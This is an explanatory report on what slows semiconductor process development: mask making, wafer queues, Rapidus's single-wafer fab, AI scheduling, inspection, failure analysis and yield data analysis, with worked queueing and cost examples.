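Some experiments can't start, or can't get past a certain layer, until the fab has a new mask. Designers first draw the pattern they want on the wafer. Light bends and blurs as it passes through the mask, which would print the wrong pattern, so software distorts the design and adds tiny extra shapes to compensate. This correction is part of computational lithography. Other software converts the result into instructions for a machine that writes the pattern onto the mask with electron beams. The mask maker then inspects the mask and ships it to the fab.

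In the 2010s, a survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, put the time to produce and ship a mask at 7.28 days for 28 nm and 12.82 days for the 20 nm and 16 nm generation. It fell to 8.67 days at 14 nm, and mask makers expected 9.52 days at 10 nm and 7 nm. Semiconductor Engineering suggested that the peak came from the switch to multiple patterning, which mask makers then got better at, but the survey didn't cover the causes.

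Mask writing was the main reason for the longer turnaround times, according to Semiconductor Engineering. A conventional machine drew the shapes with a single beam, so more complicated patterns took longer. In 2017 a new machine with 262,144 beams could write an optical mask in 10 hours instead of 30, regardless of the number of shapes. The 20 hours saved would be about 9 percent of a 9.52-day turnaround.

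In 2024, Semiconductor Engineering listed multi-beam writers among the main trends in mask making, alongside AI inspection and masks with curved shapes. Curved shapes can print more accurately but require more data and calculation, so they may use up some of the time that the new writers save. Without a newer survey, it is hard to tell whether masks now arrive sooner than in 2017.

The calculations have become faster too. NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys have reported 40- to 60-fold speedups for parts of computational lithography, but these don't shorten writing, inspection or shipping. Suppose the calculation used to take ten days (an invented figure) and production another nine and a half. If the whole calculation ran 40 times faster, it would take six hours, and the total would fall from 19.5 days to just under 10. That would halve the wait for the mask, but a further 40-fold speedup would save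 less than six hours.

Even that saving doesn't always shorten the experiment. Many experiments change only a recipe, such as the power of an etch, and reuse the existing masks. A lot that needs a new mask at layer 40 can start before the mask is ready, because at 1 to 1.5 days per layer the lot takes about six to eight weeks to reach that layer. A mask that arrives within three weeks doesn't delay the lot.

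A lot that needs a new mask for its first layer can't start until the mask arrives, and neither can a short loop that tests a new pattern. If the mask takes ten days and processing the wafers takes only four, faster calculation could bring the result forward by days.

A complete set of masks is also expensive. A contributor to the SemiWiki thread paid $2.5 million to get a 5 nm lot processed ten days sooner and said that this added less than 20 percent to the cost of the masks, so the set must have cost more than $12.5 million. At such prices, a team has good reason to save its design changes for the next test chip. An idea that needs a new mask may therefore have to wait for that chip, even if the mask takes only a week to make.

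## Ways to shorten the wait for wafers

Engineers can get results sooner by running only part of the process or by moving lots through the fab faster. Most of these methods are old, and most fabs use some of them. The Japanese start-up Rapidus has designed a whole fab around short wafer times.

### Short loops

A short loop, which runs wafers through only some of the process steps, can save the most time because wafers that skip a step avoid both its processing and its queue. If a process with 100 mask layers takes 120 days, an experiment that needs only three of those layers takes less than four days.

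A team could test contact-hole etching in a short loop by laying the silicon dioxide film over a simple conducting layer instead of over transistors. Within days, the team would know whether more etching power opens more holes.

A test on a short-loop wafer wouldn't show what the extra power does to the rest of the chip. On a real chip, the film lies over transistors and isn't perfectly flat, so some holes have to be deeper than others. The plasma can also leave electric charge on the wafer, which may damage the thin insulating layers in the transistors. The short-loop wafer has no transistors, so the test would miss this damage. It also skips the later heating steps, which can change the resistance of the contacts.

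A team can catch some of these effects by starting with partly finished wafers. The fab processes a stock of wafers through the transistor layers in advance and stores them until the team has an idea to test. But exposed surfaces can oxidize or pick up contamination, so the fab can safely pause processing only at certain points. The stored wafers may also be out of date by the time the team needs them.

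Short loops help most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose a short loop takes 10 days of wafer time and a full run takes 120. Four short loops in a row, followed by a full run to confirm the result, take 160 days, while four full runs take 480. But if the team already knows which four settings to compare, it can put them all in one split lot and have results from finished chips in 120 days.

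### Hot lots

A hot lot goes to the front of every queue. It still has to wait for the machine to finish its current lot, and the hot lot's own processing takes as long as any other lot's.

At the etching machine in the earlier example, which was busy 90 percent of the time, the average lot waited nine hours for one hour of etching. With the same random arrivals and process times, the standard result for a queue with two levels of priority gives these waits:

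| Share of lots with priority | Average wait for hot lots (hours) | Average wait for other lots (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 16.4 |

When one lot in 20 is hot, it gets through the step in about two hours instead of ten, and the others wait less than half an hour longer. The average over all lots is nine hours in every row, because priority changes only their order. A fab that mostly makes chips for sale can therefore speed up a few experiments with little delay to its other lots. In a development fab, where nearly every lot is an experiment, speeding up one experiment delays another.

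Hot lots cause more delay in practice than the table shows, because they also reduce the fab's capacity. Operators may hold a machine idle until a hot lot arrives, or change the machine's setup for that one lot. If this takes 2 percent of the etcher's available time, the etcher is in effect 92 percent busy, and the average wait rises from 9 hours to 11.5.

In *Up and Running with Rapidus*, Koike (2025), Rapidus's chief executive, said a conventional fab takes 120 days to run a standard lot through the whole process and 50 days to run a "super hot" one. If both lots have the same number of wafers, the standard lot must spend at least 70 of its 120 days (58 percent) waiting. That is close to the 60 to 71 percent implied by the SemiWiki contributor's ratios. Koike's slides describe the figures only as in-house research data.

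### Smaller lots and spare machines

Smaller lots would reduce the time a wafer spends waiting for the rest of its own lot, which priority does not. In Leachman's example, a lot spends 45 minutes at the lithography scanner, although each wafer needs about a minute. For a lot of 25 wafers, that leaves 20 minutes for loading and other overhead. With the same overhead, a lot of 13 wafers would take 33 minutes, saving 20 hours over 100 exposures. The savings would be larger at steps that take longer per wafer.

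But smaller lots mean more trips for the vehicles and more loading for the machines. If the scanner can't prepare for one lot while it exposes another, it handles 33 wafers an hour in lots of 25 but only 24 an hour in lots of 13. If a fab halves its lot size and changes nothing else, its queues may grow.

Experiments with fewer wafers are also less precise. If a team divides 12 wafers instead of 24 among three treatments, each group has four wafers instead of eight. The error in each group's average due to random differences between wafers is then about 41 percent larger. The team gets its answer sooner but is more likely to miss a real improvement.

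Spare capacity shortens the queues at busy machines. Suppose a development fab has one EUV machine that takes an hour per lot and is busy 80 percent of the time, so the average lot waits four hours. If the fab buys a second machine and splits the work between them, each is busy 40 percent of the time and the average wait falls to about 11 minutes. A lot that needs 30 EUV exposures would finish almost five days sooner, and one breakdown would no longer stop every experiment.

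The second machine would cost $150 million at SemiAnalysis's price, or about 1.5 percent of the nearly $10 billion that TechInsights gives as the cost of developing a leading-edge node. That looks like good value if the queue for EUV is delaying the node. A third machine would be much harder to justify, because it could save less than six hours over the whole process.

### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

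Rapidus was founded in 2022 and has a fab in Hokkaido, a licence to IBM's 2 nm technology and heavy backing from the Japanese state. In his slides, Koike promises 15 days for a hot lot, compared with 50 for a standard one.

The main change is to process wafers one at a time at every front-end step (the steps that build the chip on the wafer). According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, Intel, Samsung and TSMC already do this for patterning, plasma etching and some kinds of deposition, but use batches for other steps, such as oxidation, cleaning and annealing (heating the wafer to repair or change its materials).

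An example with invented figures shows how much delay batches can cause. A furnace holds four lots and takes five hours, and a new lot arrives every hour and a half. The average lot waits 2.25 hours for the batch to fill. All four lots then reach the next machine together, which takes an hour per lot, so they wait another hour and a half on average. The average lot therefore takes 8.75 hours to get from the furnace queue to the start of the next step. A single-wafer machine that takes three minutes per wafer would finish a lot of 25 in 75 minutes, before the next lot arrived.

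Much depends on those three minutes. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article objected that a chemical bath can treat 24 wafers in 15 minutes, while treating them one at a time for 15 minutes each would take six hours. A single-wafer fab therefore needs faster treatments or many more machines. According to Tom's Hardware, single-wafer equipment is also more complex and expensive, and its lower output per machine could lengthen cycle times.

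Using a single-wafer machine instead of a batch machine can also shorten experiments. A batch furnace gives every wafer the same treatment, so testing nine recipes takes nine runs, or 45 hours at five hours each. A single-wafer machine can change its settings between wafers. At three minutes each, it could treat nine wafers in about half an hour, plus the time it needs to settle at each new setting. Ishimaru (2024), a Rapidus executive, makes this argument in the presentation *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, with a chart of experiment time against the number of parameters. The saving applies only to the step under study, and the wafers still have to go through the others.

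Ishimaru's slides also include a simulation that Koike presented in 2000, when he ran Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture between Hitachi and the Taiwanese chip maker UMC. Compared with a fab that mixed batch and single-wafer machines, a fab with only single-wafer machines had a cycle time 40 percent shorter with 25-wafer lots and 60 percent shorter with 13-wafer lots. The chart also has two unexplained labels, −15% and −30%.

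Those reductions would shorten 120 days to 72 days and 48 days. The promised 50 days is close to the simulated result for half-size lots, so much of the gain may come from using smaller lots, although the simulation is about 25 years old.

Rapidus is also changing how wafers travel. In most large fabs, vehicles on overhead rails can get stuck behind one another. Koike's slides show a grid instead, inspired by automated warehouses and managed by an AI system. If the grid saved five minutes on each of 1,000 moves, a wafer lot would finish about three and a half days sooner, which is a small part of the 70 days Rapidus hopes to save.

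### What Rapidus has shown so far

Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025. Processing the wafers took 12 days, 18 hours and 44 minutes, according to Koike's slides, and testing continued until 10 July, when the company confirmed that it had working transistors. That was 24 days after the lot started, and nearly half of that time passed after the wafers were finished. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* incorrectly put this result "just 12 days after the first lot introduction".

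The lot took less time than the 15 days Rapidus promises for hot lots. One likely reason is that the new fab was almost empty, so few other lots needed the machines. The lot also probably didn't go through the whole process. Engineers can test a transistor once it has contacts and a little wiring, whereas an advanced processor typically has more than a dozen layers of wiring.

The published results fit this explanation. Koike's slides plot a transistor's current against voltage in arbitrary units and don't show a working circuit. Koike did not disclose how many functional chips the company had made, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). The lot is best understood as a short loop, though a long one, so it doesn't show that a complete 2 nm chip can get through the fab in 15 days.

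The next stage has gone less well. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026), Rapidus missed a summer 2026 target for working SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, and was still struggling with dust and particles in its cleanroom. A process that makes good single transistors can still fail to make SRAM, because a standard SRAM cell has six transistors that need contacts and wiring and have to match one another closely.

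Rapidus reportedly still had no working cell sixteen months after its transistors worked. TSMC reported a yield of over 50 percent on a 256-megabit SRAM test chip in April 2023, about two and a half years before it began volume production at 2 nm. This doesn't prove that Rapidus's wafers move slowly, because a company can run experiments quickly and still need many of them, especially in a new fab with a process it learned from someone else.

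On 3 December 2026, Rapidus postponed mass production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, while others remained due by March 2028. The company attributed the change to more demanding customer requirements, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. According to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in ITHome's *消息称 Rapidus 高性能版本 2nm PDK 延后，相应芯片无法第一时间全面量产*, SRAM performance was improving slowly, and yield would probably take time to improve even after production began.

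Outsiders have little data to judge the fab's speed by. Rapidus had not published a yield by July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, and in November it declined to discuss details of its development work. The time for the first lot appears to be the only measured wafer time it has released.

Japan's economy ministry, METI, has seen more than has been made public. A government committee reviewed Rapidus's plans and concluded that single-wafer processing and the new transport system would help to raise yield, according to METI's *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申（抄）*. The published plan, METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, omits details of transistor performance and yield to protect the company's competitive position. In April 2026, METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* still listed building the fast pilot line and demonstrating it with test chips as future work.

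Short wafer times will be harder to achieve as Rapidus's fab fills up, because queues get longer. Rapidus plans to go from about 6,000 wafer starts a month to 25,000 within its first year of production, and it needs that volume to bring down its cost per wafer. At 25,000 a month, a 50-day wafer time would mean about 41,000 wafers in process, compared with nearly 100,000 at 120 days.

### Scheduling lots with AI

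A fab can remove some of the waiting without new machines by making better decisions about which lot goes next. The simplest approach is dispatching, where the fab uses a rule to pick a lot each time a machine becomes free. With scheduling, the fab plans ahead for many lots and machines at once. AI can predict when lots will arrive and how long they will take, or learn a dispatching policy by trial and error in a simulated fab.

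Suppose a furnace run takes five hours, one lot is waiting, and another will arrive in half an hour. A rule that always starts the furnace as soon as it is free would finish the first lot after 5 hours and the second after 10. A scheduler that accounts for the second lot would hold the furnace for half an hour, run both lots together, and finish them after 5.5 hours. On average, the lots finish two hours sooner, and the furnace makes one run instead of two.

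A scheduler can't shorten the average wait much by reordering similar lots at one machine, for the same reason that hot lots don't shorten it. It has to fill batches better, avoid setup changes or keep the busiest machines supplied with work, so the possible gain depends on how well the fab was already doing these things.

If better scheduling cut a fab's wafer time from 3 times its raw process time to 2.5 times, wafers would take a sixth less time, for example 100 days instead of 120. One practitioner writing on SemiWiki considered 2.5 easy to beat, but development lots are harder to schedule because they are less predictable.

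Gains in simulation call for different caution than gains in a running fab. In a simulation, researchers can give two schedulers the same lots and breakdowns, so any difference comes from the scheduling. But the model may leave out operators who override the schedule or engineers who put lots on hold, and the scheduler used for comparison may be simpler than one a real fab would use.

A running fab includes all of these complications, but its workload changes during the trial. If utilization at a machine fell from 90 to 88 percent, the average wait under the same random conditions would fall by 19 percent with no improvement in scheduling. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to report how busy the fab was in both periods. It also needs to cover the whole route. If lots spend a fifth of their time in the etching area, cutting that time by 10 percent shortens wafer time by only 2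 percent.

Koike's slides give no separate result for Rapidus's AI management system, so its contribution to the promised 50 days is unknown.

### The shortest possible wafer time

Neither priority nor better scheduling can bring wafer time below raw process time. The evidence on how long that is at advanced nodes is thin:

| Basis | Days | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mask layers at 5–16 hours each | 21–67 | Calculated from jms_embedded's estimate |
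| 120 days divided by 2.5–3.5 | 34–48 | Koike's figure for a conventional fab, combined with a SemiWiki contributor's ratios |
| Hot lot in a conventional fab | 50 | Koike's in-house research data |
| Hot lot in an all-single-wafer fab | 15 | Koike's in-house research data |
| Rapidus's first lot | 12.8 | Measured, but probably not the whole process |

For a conventional fab, five to seven weeks seems a reasonable estimate. The second and third rows agree fairly well, although both rely on Koike's slides. Even a hot lot sometimes waits, so its time is an upper limit on raw process time.

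Fifteen days would be a much bigger change. It would leave an average of about 15 minutes for each of 1,400 steps, including transport. A polisher that handles 60 to 80 wafers an hour would need 19 to 25 minutes for a lot of 25 wafers, and the lithography scanner would need Leachman's 45 minutes, so a 15-day lot would probably have to be small. The minimum time depends on the number of wafers and the type of machines as well as on the process, and an experiment that needs many wafers to detect a small effect may not be able to finish in 15 days.

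Shortening wafer runs would also make pauses for engineers' approval matter more. Ten days of these pauses would add 8 percent to a 120-day run but two-thirds to a 15-day run.

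## Getting data from a wafer: measurement, electrical test and failure analysis

Engineers start collecting data on a wafer during its first process step. This early data arrives quickly but reveals little about whether the chips will work. Engineers find that out by testing the chips once the wafer is finished, and working out why a chip failed can take weeks more.

| Data | What they can reveal | When engineers get them | What slows them down |
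|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Wrong pressure, power, gas flow or temperature | During the step | Matching readings to wafers |
| Dimensions and films | Line width, film thickness, alignment of layers | Minutes to hours after the step | Queues for the measuring machine |
| Optical inspection | Particles, scratches, flaws in the pattern | Hours after the step | The need to find ever smaller defects |
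| Voltage contrast | Broken connections and short circuits, some of them buried | Hours after the fab finishes a conducting layer | The large area to scan |
| Electrical tests partway | Behaviour of single transistors and contacts | After the first wiring layers | The steps needed to make wiring |
| Electrical tests at the end | Whether whole circuits work, and how fast | After the full wafer time | All the remaining steps |
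| Failure analysis | The physical fault | Days to weeks after a failed test | Locating the fault, preparing samples, queues |

### Data from each step

Sensors in an etching machine record its pressure, power and gas flows throughout the step. In the contact-hole experiment, they would show at once whether each group of wafers got the intended power, but not how deep the holes are.

Virtual metrology estimates such results from the sensor readings. Engineers train a model on wafers with both readings and measurements, and the model then predicts hole depth on every new wafer, including those nobody measures. This suits production, where the recipe stays the same. In development, engineers keep changing the recipe, so a model trained on old recipes may be wrong about the new one until they have measured more wafers.

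Measuring the width of a line or the thickness of a film usually takes minutes, but the lot has to wait for the machine. If a measurement takes 20 minutes and the machine is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is three hours, assuming the same randomness as in the etching example. Structures below the surface are harder to measure because someone may have to cut the wafer open. Using a laboratory outside the fab adds a delay of several days, according to *Fab Automated Solutions* from Thermo Fisher, which sells instruments that do this work inside the fab.

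Inspection machines look for defects over a much larger area, and smaller defects take longer to find. In 2005 the ITRS set a target of 300 square centimetres an hour for process development, at a sensitivity of 40 nanometres. At that speed, one 300-millimetre wafer takes about 2.4 hours and a lot of 25 wafers takes two and a half days. The target for volume production was ten times faster, but only for defects twice as large, and machines of the time met neither target.

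In Semiconductor Engineering's *Failure to Launch*, John Hoffman of the inspection company Nordson says that halving the spacing between features can quadruple inspection time, because it takes four times as many pixels to cover the same area when each is half as wide.

Fabs inspect only some wafers because inspection is slow and expensive. If one wafer in a lot of 25 has a fault and engineers inspect two at random, they have a 92 percent chance of missing it. More sensitive machines also detect many harmless irregularities, which must be separated from the defects that matter.

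### Faults that appear only in a circuit

Some faults can't be seen from above at any stage. *Novel E-beam Techniques for Inspection and Monitoring* (Strojwas, Brozek and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from advanced processes. Below the surface, a contact can touch the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. A via, which is a vertical connection between two layers of wiring, can have a cavity inside the metal.

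Other faults have no single location. Every transistor and wire on a path may be within its limits, but if most of them are slightly slow, the signal arrives too late. Engineers can detect this only after the wiring connects the parts into a circuit.

Fabs can test some parts before the wafer is finished. They put test structures in the strips between chips, where a saw will later cut. After the first wiring layers are made, a tester can touch these structures with probes and measure single transistors or chains of contacts. Rapidus's first working transistors were an early result of this kind, and its later trouble with SRAM shows how much such a test can miss.

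Learning from finished wafers is slow partly because engineers need a second run to confirm that a fix works. Two 120-day runs take eight months, not counting diagnosis. That agrees with Strojwas and colleagues, who say learning cycles based on end-of-line tests take several quarters.

A final test also mixes all the causes of failure. Suppose that a better etch raises the share of chips with good contacts from 95 to 98 percent, but other faults ruin 40 percent of chips regardless. The yield then rises only from 57 to 58.8 percent, which is hard to distinguish from random variation between wafers.

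### Finding electrical faults with an electron beam

Voltage-contrast inspection can find some of these faults before there is a circuit to test. An electron beam scans the wafer, and a detector forms an image from the electrons that the surface gives off. With suitable settings, the surface loses more electrons than it receives. If a contact reaches the silicon below, electrons flow up from the silicon to replace the lost ones, and the contact looks bright. If the contact hole stops short of the silicon, the metal in it becomes positively charged and pulls back some of the electrons it gives off, so it looks dark.

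The team in the contact-hole experiment could therefore count failed contacts as soon as metal had filled the holes. If that happens halfway through a 120-day process (the halfway point is assumed for illustration), they get the result 60 days before the final test, but only days before an electrical test a few wiring layers later. Most of the saving is in wafer time, because the scan takes longer than many other measurements.

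The published savings all come from articles that promote the method:

- Schroeder (2002), in *Competitive success through accelerated yield learning*, wrote that electron-beam inspection of special test chips could cut a learning cycle to days, instead of weeks or months of waiting for end-of-line tests. He ran KLA-Tencor, which had just introduced the method.
- An article in Semiconductor Digest compares hours for electron-beam data with days or weeks for conventional electrical probing.
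- Strojwas and colleagues scanned more than 20 billion pattern instances on a 7 nm product and reported that the method speeds up diagnosis "by several weeks". They work for PDF Solutions, which makes the machine.

None of them gives dates for matched cases with and without the scan. A saving of weeks is still credible because the remaining layers of an advanced process take weeks.

PDF Solutions says a full-wafer scan takes two to four hours. The machine views a strip 45 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide and moves the wafer at up to 100 millimetres a second. At top speed, scanning the whole wafer would take about 4.4 hours, so the company's estimate is roughly right if the machine can skip some areas.

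Even within the strip, the beam measures only selected points. In one case described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond Optical*, engineers needed to inspect only 2.5 percent of the area. Skipping the rest would make a scan up to 40 times faster, and the article gives a range of 20 to 100 times for the method. But engineers have to choose the points in advance, so they may miss unexpected kinds of fault.

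Scanning whole chips is still too slow. Doong, Lin and Lin (2025), also from PDF Solutions, call full-chip inspection of 300-millimetre wafers impractical for raising yield. In *Full-chip Voltage Contrast Inference Using Deep Learning*, they propose inferring the voltage contrast with a deep-learning model instead. Engineers would still have to scan or cut into some of the predicted faults to check them.

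Chip designers can make the scan more useful by adding test structures to the 5 to 15 percent of space that the logic blocks leave empty. These structures can reveal small leaks as well as complete breaks and short circuits. However, voltage-contrast images don't show whether a finished processor will run at the right speed.

### From a failed test to a physical cause

When a chip gives the wrong output in a test, the fault could be in any of its billions of transistors and connections. Failure analysis narrows the search in stages. Diagnosis software first works out which parts of the circuit could have produced the wrong output. Laboratory staff then look for faint light from a faulty transistor, or heat small areas with a laser and watch for changes in current. Once the suspect area is small enough, they cut into the chip with a beam of ions and photograph the fault with an electron microscope.

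At 2 nm, optical methods can no longer pick out the faulty part. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) describes three cases in which analysts used light to find the general area, then touched individual points in the circuit with tiny probes, working down from the first metal layer to single transistors, before they cut the sample. According to Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing*, physical analysis without such probing used to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, but the rate has fallen sharply with each node. Thermo Fisher sells nanoprobing equipment, but Lesly Endrinal, who leads failure analysis engineering at Google, also told Semiconductor Engineering that failure analysis isn't advancing as fast as chip technology.

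The whole process takes days to weeks of expert time, according to *SemiFA* (2026). In 2002, Schroeder said it could take several weeks for memory chips. Better instruments seem to have helped analysts keep up with more complicated chips, but there is little sign that analysts now get results sooner.

*SemiFA* describes a system that writes a failure report from inspection images in under a minute. An expert can take several hours to review the images and write the report. If a case takes ten working days and the review and report take four hours, the system shortens the case by 5 percent. The paper's tests of the system's reasoning used another AI model as the judge, which is weaker evidence than checking the reports against known causes.

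A better guess about where to look for a fault can save much more time. *Accelerating Failure Analysis through Scan Diagnosis and Defect‑Data Correlation for Yield Improvement* (2026) reports cutting turnaround time by more than 80 percent at advanced nodes. The method compares the locations suggested by diagnosis software with defects that inspection machines have already recorded. If the locations match, analysts presumably have much less to search. For example, a ten-day case would take less than two days, although the summary doesn't give the original turnaround time. The method can't narrow the search this way if inspection missed the fault.

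Past cases can also guide the search. *An Integrated AI Platform for Accelerating Semiconductor Failure Analysis* (2026) describes a platform, used by several laboratories, that finds similar cases among more than 50,000 past jobs in under a second. The published summary gives no figure for the time saved per case. Other laboratories lack the records such a system needs. At a 2025 meeting covered by the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2026), some teams said they kept no structured data on types of failure.

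### Preparing samples

Analysts get the sharpest images from a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the sample. In an advanced logic chip, the sample has to be only 20 to 30 nanometres thick, according to *Workflow Automation For High Volume TEM Data Production* by Blackwood, Jordan and colleagues. An operator covers the target with a protective layer, cuts trenches around it with an ion beam, lifts out the block with a needle, welds it to a holder and thins it from both sides. An operator who cuts too far may destroy the only example of a fault.

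Software can now do most of the work of preparing a TEM sample. Thermo Fisher's *Unlocking TEM preparation precision, efficiency, and robustness* (2026) shows a machine automatically thinning a sample from a 7 nm chip to about 100 nanometres. An operator did the final polishing by hand.

*Leveraging Automation of TEM Sample Preparation for Increased Throughput and Reproducible Results* (2025) describes AI software that also does the polishing. It prepared four samples from a 3 nm Apple chip. In a separate test on 30 pieces of silicon, it succeeded 96 percent of the time and reduced operator time by 40 percent. The thickness varied by 10 nanometres either way, which is a lot for a sample that should be 20 to 30 nanometres thick. The machine in Labmate Online's *New FIB-SEM enhances automated TEM sample prep* (2025) has a success rate of over 90 percent. At 90 percent, about two in three batches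 of ten samples would include at least one failure. A failure matters little if the team can take another sample from the same wafer, but it matters a lot if the fault occurred only once.

In a poll at the 2025 conference of failure analysts, reported in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, most respondents prepared samples by hand or with partial automation, and very few had tried full automation. Automation often took longer on plain films and repeating structures because of extra imaging and checks. Quality was similar in a blind comparison.

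### Hours on the instrument, days in the queue

An automatic system that works more slowly than an operator can still deliver results sooner if it runs overnight. In a study by the chip maker GlobalFoundries and the microscope maker Zeiss, published in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, an automatic system cut through a failed area in slices 5 nanometres thick and photographed each one. It ran unattended for 15.5 hours, while an operator would have needed an estimated two to three hours. The researchers thought that the system could have finished in under three hours with better settings.

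Suppose a laboratory gets 12 samples a week, and each takes an operator an average of three hours at an instrument that runs 40 hours a week. The instrument is busy 90 percent of the time. With random arrivals and processing times, the average sample waits 27 working hours, or more than three days, before its analysis starts.

If an automatic version took six hours per sample but ran day and night, it would be busy only 43 percent of the time, and the average wait would fall to four and a half hours. The whole job would take less than half a day, although the instrument is half as fast. This assumes that staff can load samples in advance. At 15.5 hours per sample, the instrument could handle only about 11 a week, and the queue would keep growing.

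Such queues are a concern for a large fab. The GlobalFoundries laboratory analyses several thousand failures a year. At three hours each, 3,000 of them would need slightly more than one instrument running every hour of the year. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Failure Analysis Takes Days…It Should Take Hours* similarly reports that a cross-section of a chip package takes 30 minutes, but manual sample preparation causes delays of days or even weeks.

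AI could also reduce the work of inspecting images, but it still needs a lot of help. GlobalFoundries and Zeiss trained a model on 25 labelled images to identify the metal layers and other structures. It worked on the first sample but made too many errors on a second one with a similar fault. They also tried three simple ways of finding the fault by comparing the images with the chip's design. Two failed because the differences between the real structures and the design were larger than the fault itself. The third found the fault, with some false alarms, but could detect only missing material, not unwanted particles.

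### What a slow answer costs

Hutcheson argues that slow laboratories helped drive some chip makers out of the race. By his arithmetic, companies that waited two weeks for an answer instead of a day were a year behind after one month and a node behind after two months. The calculation again assumes a new cycle every day, so 60 cycles with 13 extra days each add up to 780 days.

Some experiments come close to that pace. An engineer adjusting one etch recipe can process a simple test wafer in hours, cut it open, look at the holes and try again. If processing takes one day and getting the results takes another, the 25 cycles needed to test a hundred recipes take 50 days, compared with 375 days if the results take two weeks.

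For longer experiments, the same delay matters much less:

| Experiment | Wafer time (days) | Cycle with a 1-day answer (days) | Cycle with a 14-day answer (days) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recipe on simple test wafers | 1 | 2 | 15 | 650% |
| Short loop | 10 | 11 | 24 | 118% |
| Full run, at Coventor's two months | 60 | 61 | 74 | 21% |
| Full run, at Rapidus's typical figure for 2 nm | 120 | 121 | 134 | 11% |

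The table leaves out analysis and decision time, and including it would make the percentages smaller. The table also assumes that each run waits for only one laboratory result. If a 60-day lot has to stop three times for results and needs a fourth at the end, it takes 64 days when each result takes one day and 116 days when each takes two weeks, an increase of 81 percent.

Over the 8 to 12 full cycles that Coventor counts for a new process, 13 extra days per cycle would add three and a half to five months. Hutcheson places the decline between the 130 nm and 65 nm nodes, which are two generations apart, so the total delay would be seven to ten months. That could hurt a company badly, but it is far less than a node every two months. Slow short loops would lengthen the delay, while working on other experiments during the wait would shorten it.

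Hutcheson says the slow companies fell behind and most had given up by 65 nm. He doesn't name them or give their schedules. The industry also adopted copper wiring and larger wafers in the same period, and he acknowledges that people usually blame capital costs. Slow answers probably contributed, but his account can't show how much.

Late results also waste wafers, and the cycle times don't include that waste. At Jamiolkowski's 50 experimental wafers a day, a team would start 650 more wafers during those 13 days, and some would repeat a mistake that a faster laboratory would already have found.

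## Finding the cause in the data, and what fab software makers claim

Failure analysis can show that a contact hole stops short of the silicon, but the cause may lie in any of several earlier steps. The film may have been too thick, the printed opening too narrow or the etching plasma too weak. Engineers narrow down the possible causes by looking for differences in how the fab processed the wafers that failed and the wafers that worked. Yield management software gathers a fab's records in one place and searches them for such differences. It can do much of this work in minutes, and its makers advertise much shorter production ramps as a result.

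### Tracing a ring of failed chips to one chamber

Suppose three lots of 24 wafers reach final test, and 18 of the 72 wafers have a ring of failed chips halfway between the centre and the edge. The engineers first collect the records. According to Semiconductor Engineering, test results, inspection images and lot histories usually sit in different databases, and some data stay on the machine that produced them. Engineers at the Japanese chip maker Renesas sometimes had to wait overnight for data to download from a remote server before they could start, according to Yu (2023), in *Improved Yield, Test and Quality*.

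They then align the records so that every number is matched to the right lot, wafer and position. One database may count chips from the top left of the wafer and another from the centre. A chip that failed one test and passed a second may appear twice. Renesas had bought several companies, each with its own names for test equipment and its own rules for retests. Yu, who works at Renesas, reports that data-loading errors fell from about 5,000 to fewer than 20 as the company standardized its data.

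Once the data are aligned, software can look for a pattern. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach for Spatial Filtering* (2020) divides this task into removing scattered, random failures from the wafer map and grouping the rest into shapes. A ring suggests a process that varies with distance from the centre, such as plasma etching, polishing or spinning liquid resist onto the wafer. The shape may not identify which process is responsible, because wafer maps with different labels can look very similar, as *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) points out. Its method chooses the next diagnostic action according to how ambiguous the pattern is.

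Commonality analysis uses the wafers' histories to narrow the choice further. For each machine, software compares the wafers that went through it with the wafers that didn't. The etching machine in this example has four chambers, each of which treats one wafer at a time. The ring appears on 17 of the 18 wafers that went through chamber C and on one of the 54 that went through the other chambers.

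Such a large difference is easy to see, but a smaller one could be hard to tell apart from false alarms. If the process has 1,000 steps with four chambers each, the software makes 4,000 comparisons. A statistical test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag about 40 chambers with nothing wrong.

The engineers still have to confirm the cause. Chamber C's sensor log shows that its plasma power began to drift three weeks before the lots went through. They etch one test wafer in chamber C and another in chamber A, measure the depth of the holes from the centre of each wafer to its edge, and find that chamber C's holes are too shallow in a ring. They open the chamber and replace a worn part. To show that the repair stops the chips from failing, they need wafers that have gone through the repaired chamber and the rest of the process.

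The table gives plausible times for each step if the etch comes halfway through a 120-day process. Only the overnight download comes from a real case.

| Step | With separate databases | With linked records | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting records | A night to several days | Minutes | Records that the fab has kept |
| Aligning them | Hours to days | Minutes | Someone to resolve mismatches |
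| Finding the pattern | Hours | Seconds to minutes | Enough failed chips to form a shape |
| Linking it to a chamber | Hours to days | Minutes | Enough wafers from each chamber |
| Checking the chamber | One to two days | One to two days | Test wafers and a measurement |
| Confirming on finished chips | About 60 days | About 60 days | New wafers and the remaining steps |

If the ring consists of contacts that never reached the silicon, a voltage-contrast scan could confirm the repair within days.

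### Missing records and too few wafers

Software can't trace a problem to its cause if the necessary records no longer exist. Dieter Rathei, chief executive of the yield software company DR Yield, told Semiconductor Engineering about a case in which test data clearly pointed to the chambers of one machine. Only that machine had stored which wafer went through which chamber, and those records were gone by the time the wafers were tested. The engineers had to wait for new wafers to get from that machine to the test.

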